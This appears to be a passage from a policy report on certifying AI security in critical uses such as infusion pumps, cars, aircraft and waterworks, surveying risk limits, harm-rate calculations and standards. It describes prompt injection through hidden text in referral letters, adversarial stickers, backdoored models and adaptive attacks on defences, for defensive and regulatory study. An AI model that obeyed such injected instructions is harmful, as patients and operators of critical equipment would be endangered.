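*AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard that the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC sent out for comment in May, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It defines acceptable risk as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society", which gives a pump maker no number to apply.

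Teichmann points out that the Act ties providers' duties to the state of the art, so a risk that is acceptable today may become unacceptable once better defences are established. Under the draft standard, the state of the art means generally accepted good practice, which need not include experimental research, so a provider might not yet have to adopt a design like CaMeL.

### Levy and Perl's two stages

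Levy and Perl want a public authority to choose the number. Their proposal has two stages:

1. The authority fixes an acceptable failure probability, δ, and an input domain, ε, which is the range of variation the system must cope with, such as glare or sensor noise. It publishes both before any testing.
2. The developer uses the RoMA method to calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate. The system gets a certificate only if that bound is no higher than δ.

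They compare the first stage to setting a speed limit, a choice that engineers cannot make by calculation. Some people will die in accidents at any limit, and society accepts this in return for being able to travel.

In the second stage, RoMA uses the confidence scores that the model gives its strongest wrong answer as an image changes at random. If these scores follow a bell curve, or a standard transformation makes them do so, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often a score would cross a set threshold. An extension, gRoMA, repeats this for many images of one category, such as pedestrians, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. If the scores don't fit a bell curve, the developer can narrow the range of inputs until they do, or test every input, which is feasible only for small problems.

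RoMA has done well in tests where the right answer is known. On the small collision-avoidance networks, its estimates were within 1% of an exact count and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. In a test of a language model with random typing errors, it estimated robustness at 94.44% when the true figure was 94.61%.

Levy and Perl illustrate the proposal with a car's automatic emergency braking. They take the limit from aviation, one failure in a billion hours, and divide it among three conditions: glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise. For each condition, they multiply the failure probability by how often the car meets that condition, and the three results must add up to no more than δ. They give no figures for the individual conditions, so the ones in this table are invented.

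| Condition | Share of driving hours | Failures allowed per billion hours in that condition | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 1% | 40 | 0.4 |
| Scratched lens | 0.1% | 300 | 0.3 |
| Sensor noise | 100% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 1.0 |

The case study reports no measured failure rate, and Levy and Perl call it a proof of concept. A real test at this limit would be very hard. They calculate the margin for sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, which gives √(ln 100 / (2*n*)) for *n* images at 99% confidence. Reducing that margin to one in a billion requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take about 73,000 years to test at a million images a second. They acknowledge that the inequality is conservative. A simple pass-or-fail test would need only about 4.6 billion images with no failures.

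The bell curve is a more serious problem. An outcome with a probability of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the middle of the curve, where a sample of ordinary size contains no data, so RoMA would have to assume that the curve keeps its shape that far out. The error of 0.17 percentage points in the language-model test was small for that test's purpose, but it is 1.7 million times a limit of one in a billion.

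The limit is also set per hour, while RoMA estimates the chance of an error per altered image. The case study doesn't explain how to convert between the two. The conversion depends on how many misread images it takes to stop the car from braking.

Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks, so the certificate would remain valid even if someone were selling jackets that hide pedestrians from the camera. Such an attack would be difficult to include in the budget, because if it worked 25% of the time, one attempt per 250 million hours of driving would use up the whole budget.

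The first stage is the stronger half of the proposal. If an authority publishes a limit in advance, patients and drivers can object to it, and a developer can't adjust it after seeing the test results. According to Levy and Perl, no major jurisdiction has set such limits for high-risk AI.

### Fingerprint and face locks

Android's rules for phone makers already limit how manipulable fingerprint and face locks may be. They sort these locks into three classes, largely by spoof acceptance rate, which is how often a lock accepts a fake such as a silicone finger or a printed photo. For the simpler kinds of fake, the strongest class may accept at most 7% of attempts and the middle class at most 20%, while the weakest class may accept more.

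The class determines what the lock is allowed to do. A lock in the strongest class can release the cryptographic keys that a banking app uses to approve a payment. A lock in the weakest class can open the phone but can't approve anything inside an app, and the owner has to enter the PIN more often.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies login technology, tests locks against each kind of fake separately, so a lock that does well against paper fingers can still fail on silicone ones. In 2018 the alliance allowed up to 20% of attempts with each kind to succeed, and it has since tightened that limit.

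Android sets a separate limit for accidental unlocking, under which a random stranger's finger may open the lock at most once in 50,000 tries. The strongest class may therefore accept fakes 3,500 times as often as strangers' fingers. Both limits apply per attempt, so neither depends on how many thieves there are.

A 7% limit is quite loose. If attempts were independent, at least one of five tries would succeed 30% of the time. Phone makers can accept this because a thief needs the phone and a copy of the owner's finger, has to get lucky before the lock demands a PIN, and must start again for the next phone. GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% on Gray Swan's attacks is a similar rate, but an attacker can send the same text to thousands of hospitals at almost no cost. The 7% limit therefore shouldn't be copied for language models, though the practice of linking permissions to test results would be worth copying.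 A hospital could let a model that resists attacks well book appointments, and let a weaker one only draft letters.

### From attacks to harm

To compare attacks with a safety ceiling, an engineer has to estimate how often they lead to harm:

harm rate = attack attempts per hour × chance of success × chance that the barriers fail

The barriers are everything that can stop a manipulated model from injuring a patient, such as a dose limit or a pharmacist. For illustration, a ceiling of 10⁻⁷ harmful events per hour on one pump would mean a risk of about one in 140,000 for a patient who spends three days on it. The table shows how often the barriers may fail under different assumptions.

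| Attack attempts per hour | Chance of success | Barriers may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ (one in 14 months) | 25% | 0.4% of the time |
| 10⁻⁴ | 2% | 5% of the time |
| 0.1 (one in ten hours) | 25% | 4 times in a million |
| 0.1 | 2% | 50 times in a million |

In the first row, the barriers have to reduce the risk by a factor of 250, which is within the range of a SIL 2 safety function. In the third row, they have to reduce it by a factor of 250,000, which exceeds the SIL 4 maximum of 100,000. The model and the pump are the same in both rows, and the only difference is that attackers are more active in the third, perhaps because somebody published a method that works.

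The attempt rate is therefore the most important number in the calculation and the least certain. A hospital can count the attacks it detects but not the ones it misses, and past attacks are a poor guide to future ones. It would be sensible to do the calculation for a range of rates to find the one at which the system stops being acceptable. The hospital could then monitor attacks and disconnect the model well before they reach that rate.

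David C suggests a way to avoid relying on the second number, the chance that an attempt succeeds. He equates the worst impact of a prompt injection with what an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools, which means setting that chance to 100% in the formula. At 10⁻⁴ attempts per hour, the barriers can then fail at most 0.1% of the time. This is only four times as strict as the 0.4% limit for a model that is fooled a quarter of the time.

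The third number must be the chance that the barriers fail *against this attack*. The pump's limit of 10 mg an hour fails every time against the hidden sentence, because the sentence specifies only 8 mg. With 10⁻⁴ attempts per hour and 25% success, the harm rate would be 250 times the ceiling.

### Safety cases and doubts about them

An engineer who makes this calculation has to persuade somebody else that the numbers are right. A safety case does this by breaking a claim into smaller ones and attaching evidence to each. For the pump, the main claim might be that a manipulated model causes a dangerous overdose less than once in ten million hours. The case would then have to establish several other claims:

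- The pump enforces the patient's limit, as code review and tests confirm.
- The pharmacy records behind that limit are correct, as an audit confirms.
- An attacker can't alter those records, as a penetration test suggests.
- Attacks are no more frequent than the calculation assumes, as monitoring suggests.

Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong. For example, a nurse may raise the limit by hand when a patient is in pain. Security claims need more frequent review than most, because a new attack can make them false even if the system hasn't changed.

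Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, asked how confident a reader can be in a safety case's argument. Their example was a fragment of an argument about whether a model could help hackers, but the arithmetic applies to any safety case. The fragment had seven components, all of which had to hold, so 95% confidence in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). With 100 components, each would need 99.95%. Barrett and colleagues think such confidence would be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about future events. Several independent arguments for the same claim might help.

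Confidence in the argument is separate from the probability in the claim. Barrett and colleagues compare this confidence to that of a weather forecaster who says tomorrow will be sunny and is right in 19 out of 20 such forecasts. The distinction matters a great deal when the claimed rate is very low. Suppose the hospital is 95% confident that the harm rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, but the rate would be 10⁻³ if the argument were wrong. The expected rate is then about 0.05 × 10⁻³, or 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 500 times the claimed rate. Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so improving the claimed rate to 10⁻⁸ would hardly reduce it.

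Standards for car electronics and aircraft software specify how much assurance work a given level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues note that the most advanced AI models have no such standard, so developers decide for themselves when they have done enough. They still recommend assessing confidence, mainly because searching for doubts improves the argument, and they want people from outside the company to take part. This seems right, and a regulator should probably treat the final confidence percentage as a rough guide and focus more on the list of unresolved doubts.

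### Excluding some uses

David C and the American and Australian agencies in effect advise keeping language models out of some critical jobs. The AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring by governments, but doesn't ban using easily fooled models to control equipment. Teichmann argues that a provider shouldn't deploy a high-risk system if even state-of-the-art measures can't make its risk acceptable, but Article 9 largely leaves the provider to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

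Excluding a model can also lead to deaths if it would have done the job better than people do. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model that sets morphine doses makes fewer mistakes than tired doctors and so prevents one death per million pump-hours. Suppose also that there are 10⁻⁴ attacks per hour, that 25% of them successfully manipulate the model, and that each of these that also gets past the barriers kills a patient.

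If the barriers never stop an attack, attackers kill 25 patients for each one the model saves, and the hospital should clearly not use it. If the barriers fail only 1% of the time, attackers kill one patient for every four the model saves, and the three rules then give different answers. The model passes the comparison with the doctors it replaces because fewer patients die overall. It exceeds the ceiling of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour because attacks kill 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ patients per hour. Under ALARP, the hospital may use it only after adding every further barrier whose cost isn't grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes.

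A strict ceiling would therefore lead to more deaths in this example. But a hospital can measure the lives saved in ordinary use by running a trial, while the number of attacks is a guess that could be wrong by a factor of 1,000. That uncertainty is a good reason to exclude a model that acts without anyone's approval when no independent check can recognise a harmful action. It is a much weaker reason when a simple guard can enforce the safety rule, as with the unmanned aircraft that must stay inside its airspace.

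A hospital can often keep much of the benefit by letting the model suggest a dose and having a pharmacist set it. This helps only if the pharmacist checks the suggestions, because a pharmacist who approves every one has in effect given the model control of the pump. Levy and Perl cite research showing that people who supervise busy automated systems tend to trust them too much. The hospital can test for this by planting wrong doses among the suggestions. If pharmacists miss 30 out of 100 wrong doses, this check fails about 30% of the time, far above the 0.4% limit in the first row of the table.

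## Standards and laws for AI security in critical uses

Standards exist largely to settle in advance how much failure is acceptable, so that a hospital doesn't have to decide for itself how many wrong doses its pharmacists can miss. A useful standard for a model that attackers may try to fool would cover deliberate attacks, prescribe tests and set a pass mark. Most of the documents that apply to critical uses of AI, or soon will, cover attacks in some form. Few prescribe tests in much detail, and none seems to set a numerical limit on how easily attackers can fool a model.

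### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act complements the risk-management rule in Article 9 by requiring high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Providers must make these systems resilient to attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures against data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. Article 15 doesn't name prompt injection, but an instruction hidden in a referral letter is clearly an attempt by a third party to alter an output.

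The words "third parties" in Article 15 leave out some attackers. A technician who talks a chemical plant's assistant into explaining how to bypass an interlock is an authorised user, although a court might decide that he had exceeded his authority. A dishonest developer who sells a bank a model with a hidden backdoor is the provider, the party that Article 15 makes responsible for defending the system.

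Article 15 doesn't prescribe tests or set limits. Providers must tell users what level of robustness and cybersecurity they have tested for, but can choose how to measure it. The details are supposed to come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows such a standard, authorities assume it has met the matching legal requirement unless someone shows otherwise (a "presumption of conformity").

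### The draft standard for Article 15

The standard for Article 15's security requirements is CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft numbered prEN 18282. The draft says that AI-specific cybersecurity risks "cannot be fully eliminated" and that its measures aim for an appropriate level of resilience but do not guarantee protection against all possible attacks.

The draft gives measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each threat that Article 15 lists. On the morphine ward, software that strips invisible text from letters would help prevent an attack, and an alarm for refused pump settings would help detect one. The staff could respond by setting doses by hand, and the developer could try to resolve the weakness by retraining the model. The pump's limit of 3 mg an hour would be a control, which the draft defines as a measure that limits or contains the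 consequences of an attack.

The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a small change, which describes pixel noise better than a large sticker on a road sign. But it also covers "model evasion", a broader term for any attack that makes a system misbehave on particular inputs. Its definition of data poisoning includes tampering with documents that a finished system retrieves. It also defines prompt injection, both by the user and through outside material. Although prompt injection is the attack that most threatens agents, the measures for generative AI take up at most a little more than one page out of about twelve pages of measures.

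The draft has separate clauses on testing for poisoning, adversarial examples and leaks of confidential information, and on red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. Other clauses cover which events require a new test and what testers should assume the attacker knows. That assumption can greatly change the result, as it did when Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON's secret check.

The clause on acceptance criteria comes last and shares a single page with four other headings. It can hardly set limits for pumps, power grids and everything else the Act covers, and probably leaves them to the provider. CEN and CENELEC promise objective criteria for deciding whether a security measure achieves its goal, but a filter can achieve its goal of blocking most hidden instructions while one patient still gets 8 mg an hour. The draft relies on the provider's general risk management to decide which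 risks are acceptable, and the companion draft on risk management doesn't specify an acceptable level either.

If a technique isn't reasonably attainable for their kind of system, providers can also use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This is sensible, since nobody can prove a large language model robust, but the result then depends on how critically someone reads the justification.

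The draft went out for comment on 7 May 2026, and the German standards body DIN accepted comments until 15 July. A catalogue entry for the CEN and CENELEC draft gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date, but that date may slip. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed April and August 2025 deadlines for the full set of high-risk standards. By October only one of these standards, on quality management, had been published. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it took legal effect on 14 October.

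To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip the final vote if the comment stage went well. They would then leave any comments for the next edition. If they skip the final vote on prEN 18282, its first edition will look much like the May draft.

### Postponed duties and products outside Article 15

Article 15 should have applied to many systems from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it, partly because the standards were late. The new date depends on the product:

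| Use of AI | When Article 15 applies |
|---|---|
| Safety components of critical infrastructure, such as water and power supplies | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices that need outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Not directly; equivalent rules due by 2 August 2028 |
| Cars and aircraft | Not directly; their own regulators must take equivalent requirements into account |

The Omnibus also redefined "safety component" to cover any component whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. Software meant only to improve efficiency may therefore qualify if an attacker could use it to cause harm. For example, if a waterworks used a model to save money on chlorine and an attacker could make it add a dangerous amount, the model would probably count as a safety component.

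Some manufacturers will be able to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital parts, as far as their declaration covers those requirements. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* announced the first standard for that law on 18 November. The law requires products, where applicable, to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, a rule evidently written with conventional software in mind. Read literally, it would exclude almost any product in which a language model reads outside text. Regulators will presumably read it less strictly, but they will have to decide how it applies to a weakness that no patch removes.

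### Aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes this as a first step, with a second proposal planned for 2026 to write the general framework into the rules for particular areas of aviation. Separate EASA guidance has a section on information security for machine learning. Applicants should identify the threats that machine learning adds, document how they will counter them, and check that the countermeasures work, using attacks and a standard of success that they choose themselves.

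Manufacturers also need a standard for the engineering itself. SAE International, an American engineering body, and EUROCAE, which writes standards for aviation electronics in Europe, set up a joint committee in 2019. It is writing a standard for aircraft equipment that contains machine learning, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. Slides from the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), set a publication target of June 2026, while the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gave the end of 2026. The standard does not seem to have been published yet.

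The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade body for American manufacturers, has warned that this work leaves out attacks. Aviation's existing security standards mainly concern tampering with an aircraft's electronics or data, and they exclude physical attacks. Painting a false line on a taxiway involves no electronic intrusion, so a camera system that follows the line could still comply with both a machine-learning standard that leaves out attacks and a security standard that excludes physical ones.

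### Road vehicles

Standards for cars are divided in a similar way. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, specifically dangerous behaviour caused by inadequate model outputs, systematic errors and random hardware faults. Attacks fall mainly under ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 standard for cybersecurity engineering. Engineers who follow it list what needs protection, work out how an attacker could reach it, and rate the harm and feasibility of each attack. They combine the ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5, and the manufacturer decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

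One permitted way to rate attack feasibility uses much the same factors as the Common Criteria, so it has the same problem with copied attacks. Under the standard, a manufacturer can rate the attack as hard based on the effort of designing a sticker, or as easy based on the effort of printing the finished design.

In the EU and many other markets, UN Regulation No. 155 requires a car maker to have an approved system for managing cybersecurity before it can get approval for a new type of car. It also lists threats that manufacturers must consider. The listed threat most similar to a sticker attack is manipulating what a sensor measures, and the regulation's example is a magnet used to fool a gearbox sensor. Approval authorities test a sample of each manufacturer's defences on a real vehicle, but the regulation sets no limit on how often an attack may succeed.

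### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for more evidence about attacks than most regulators do. In its guidance on cybersecurity for medical devices, updated in June 2025, it asks manufacturers for a threat model and the results of security tests, including penetration tests, in which testers try to break in. It also advises them to rate exploitability, which is how easily an attacker could use a weakness, instead of predicting the likelihood of an attack from past incidents. An exploitability rating doesn't require an estimate of attempts per hour, the least certain number in the harm-rate calculation for the morphine pump, but it can't be compared with a limit on harm per hour.

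FDA guidance isn't binding, but since 2023 a US law has required makers of connected medical devices to show that they can keep them secure. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on devices that use AI, which lists data poisoning, model evasion and model theft among the threats to address. Reviewers decide for each device whether the evidence gives reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective, without a numerical pass mark.

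A model that only suggests a dose may fall outside medical device regulation. Under US law, some software that advises clinicians doesn't count as a medical device if they can review the basis for its advice. A hospital that follows the recommendation to keep a pharmacist in charge may therefore be using a model whose resistance to attack no regulator has examined.

In Europe, Article 15 of the AI Act will apply directly to many medical devices. But under the Omnibus, the European Union can drop individual requirements of the Act where medical-device law already gives equal protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

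### Functional safety and industrial control

IEC 61508, the standard behind the integrity levels, recommends a security analysis when malicious action is reasonably foreseeable, and refers engineers to security standards such as IEC 62443 for the method. For AI, the main document is ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024. It discusses adversarial inputs, but as a technical report it contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. ISO and IEC have been developing the TS 22440 series to turn its ideas into requirements, with guidance and worked examples.

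TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assure class I technology with existing safety standards. Those standards aren't enough for class II, but engineers can identify the properties the model needs and methods for achieving them. They can't do this for class III. The small collision-avoidance networks that verifiers can check completely might belong in class II, while a large language model would probably belong in class III.

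The report also grades systems by how they use AI. A model that makes decisions within a safety function needs much stronger justification than one that cannot affect the function. For the pump, if the dose limit is the safety function and the model can't change it, engineers can assure the limit by ordinary methods and keep the model out of the safety function.

### General AI security standards

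Several documents on AI security apply to any industry. One is EN 304 223, a set of baseline requirements from the European standards body ETSI. Its 13 principles span the whole life of an AI system and cover both data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. It requires developers to test a system's security before release and encourages them to use independent testers with relevant skills.

ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance on threats to AI systems. It was still a draft when CEN and CENELEC cited it in May 2026. In August 2025 NIST proposed "control overlays", which adapt its catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system, for five uses, including single agents and groups of agents. An overlay could include a control that restricts which tools a hospital's agent may use, and an auditor could check that the hospital had applied it. As with the controls in IEC 62443, this check would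 give little information about how easily someone can mislead the model.

| Document | Status | Deliberate attacks | Tests | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, postponed to 2027–28 | Yes, by third parties | None prescribed | "Appropriate" level |
| prEN 18282 | Draft, listed for January 2027 | Yes | Several types, including adversarial | Probably left to the provider |
| EASA's proposal and guidance | Proposal; guidance in use | Yes, in the guidance | Applicant checks its own countermeasures | No number for attacks |
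| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | Left out, according to the trade body | For ordinary performance | None for attacks |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published 2024 | Mainly left to ISO/SAE 21434 | For safety | None for attacks |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Published 2021 | Yes | Methods left to the manufacturer | Manufacturer decides |
| FDA guidance | Cybersecurity in force; AI draft from 2025 | Yes | Yes, including penetration tests | Case by case |
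| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published 2024; TS 22440 to follow | Discussed | None required | None |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published | Yes | Required, but method left open | None |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Draft in May 2026 | Yes | Guidance only | None |
| NIST overlays | Proposed 2025 | Yes | Checks that controls exist | None |

### Agreed attackers and repeatable tests

A pass mark would mean little at present, because nearly all these documents let developers decide what kind of attacker to test against. One pump maker could test against a patient who edits her own letter, and another could test against a criminal gang with a copy of the model. Their results would not be comparable even if both reported the same percentage.

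An agreed threat model for each use would fix this. For hospital agents that read outside documents, it might specify an attacker who can put any text in a referral letter, knows how the defences work, can practise on a private copy of the model and has $10,000 to spend. Hospitals could then debate the details once, in public, instead of having to look for each supplier's assumptions in an appendix.

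The tests also need to give similar results when different people run them. Stored attacks are easy to repeat but go out of date, while two teams of skilled human attackers may get very different results. Testers could fix the budget, the number of attempts and the rules for judging success. They could then combine a secret, regularly replaced set of attacks with a period of attacks by people.

Laboratories could also test themselves on models with planted weaknesses, much as the organisers of the verification competition hid counterexamples in some of the problems. If a laboratory finds only 12 of 20 planted weaknesses, a clean report from it is weak evidence that a model is safe, and its customers should know this.

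### Laboratories qualified to run the tests

In the EU, outside assessments are done by notified bodies, which are companies that governments authorise to check products. The EU's Omnibus allows bodies that already assess products such as medical devices to assess those products' AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. They will need to be designated under the AI Act by the time this period ends in January 2028, about six months before Article 15 applies to medical devices. A new set of codes will record which types of AI each body is competent to assess. This is useful because a laboratory good at attacking image classifiers may know little about agents.

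There may still be too few people with the right skills. The companies that normally inspect infusion pumps have few people who can attack AI models as AISI's testers do. Many critical systems won't go to an outside laboratory. Among the uses that the Act lists separately from regulated products, only biometric systems may need a notified body, so the supplier of a model that helps run a waterworks can assess its own work.

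### Certificates for models that change

A certificate for a bridge can last for years, but a hosted AI model can change much more often. If a developer updates the model every six weeks and a full security evaluation takes eight, each version will be replaced before its evaluation is finished. A hospital using the model may not even know that it has changed.

Regulators have begun to set rules for planned changes. The FDA lets a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" that describes future modifications, the tests for each one and the results required to pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The AI Act similarly requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, unless the provider planned the change and included it in the original assessment. UN Regulation No. 156 requires car manufacturers to check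 whether a software update affects anything an authority has approved. ETSI tells developers to treat a major update as a new model and repeat the security tests.

These rules suit planned improvements better than urgent responses to new attacks. For conventional software, the FDA usually doesn't ask to review a change made only to strengthen security. That is reasonable for a patch, but retraining the dosing model to resist a new kind of hidden sentence may also change the doses it chooses for patients whose letters haven't been tampered with. The retrained model therefore needs safety tests as well as attack tests, and the old model stays vulnerable to the attack during that testing.

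The Omnibus may encourage companies to leave vulnerable models unfixed. If a provider sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before the new rules apply, it can keep selling the same type afterwards without meeting them, unless the design changes significantly. Retraining a model to resist attacks could count as a significant change, and the company would then have to meet all the new rules, including a complete assessment.

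A workable scheme would probably tie each certificate to the exact model, identified by a signed hash, and to its instructions, tools and filters. If the dose limit changed, engineers would have to retest it. If the model's parameters changed, people or programs would have to adapt their attacks to the new version, because replaying the old attacks would show only whether those still work. Hospitals would also need a contractual right to keep using the certified version until the next one passed.

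### Whether to set numerical limits now

Regulators have good reason not to set a limit on attack success rates yet. If a regulator had set a limit of 5% and tested with stored attacks, the spotlighting defence would have passed easily, although adaptive attacks nearly always got past it. A harmonised standard would make this mistake worse, because the presumption of conformity would also give the supplier legal protection.

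Standards also change slowly. The aviation committee has been working since 2019, while AISI's hardest simulated network went from unbroken to broken within months. A numerical limit that a committee sets today could be far too lenient by the time it takes effect. It could also be too strict for a harmless use and keep out a model that would save lives.

While regulators wait to set numerical limits, each company will choose its own thresholds under Article 9 of the EU AI Act, and outsiders may never see them. Regulators could instead publish provisional limits that expire after a year. They could link these limits to what a model is allowed to do, as Android does for fingerprint locks.

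Standards and laws could be stricter about the parts that engineers already know how to measure. A regulator could tell designers to assume that an attacker fully controls the model, then require the barriers around it to meet an existing integrity level. For the morphine pump, the dose limit and the breathing monitor would have numerical targets, but the model would not. The developer would still have to publish the results of an agreed attack test, with the date and the attacker's budget. Where no barrier could meet the target, as when a harmful output looks just like a good one, the model could not be used for that job until someone found a better way to check its output.
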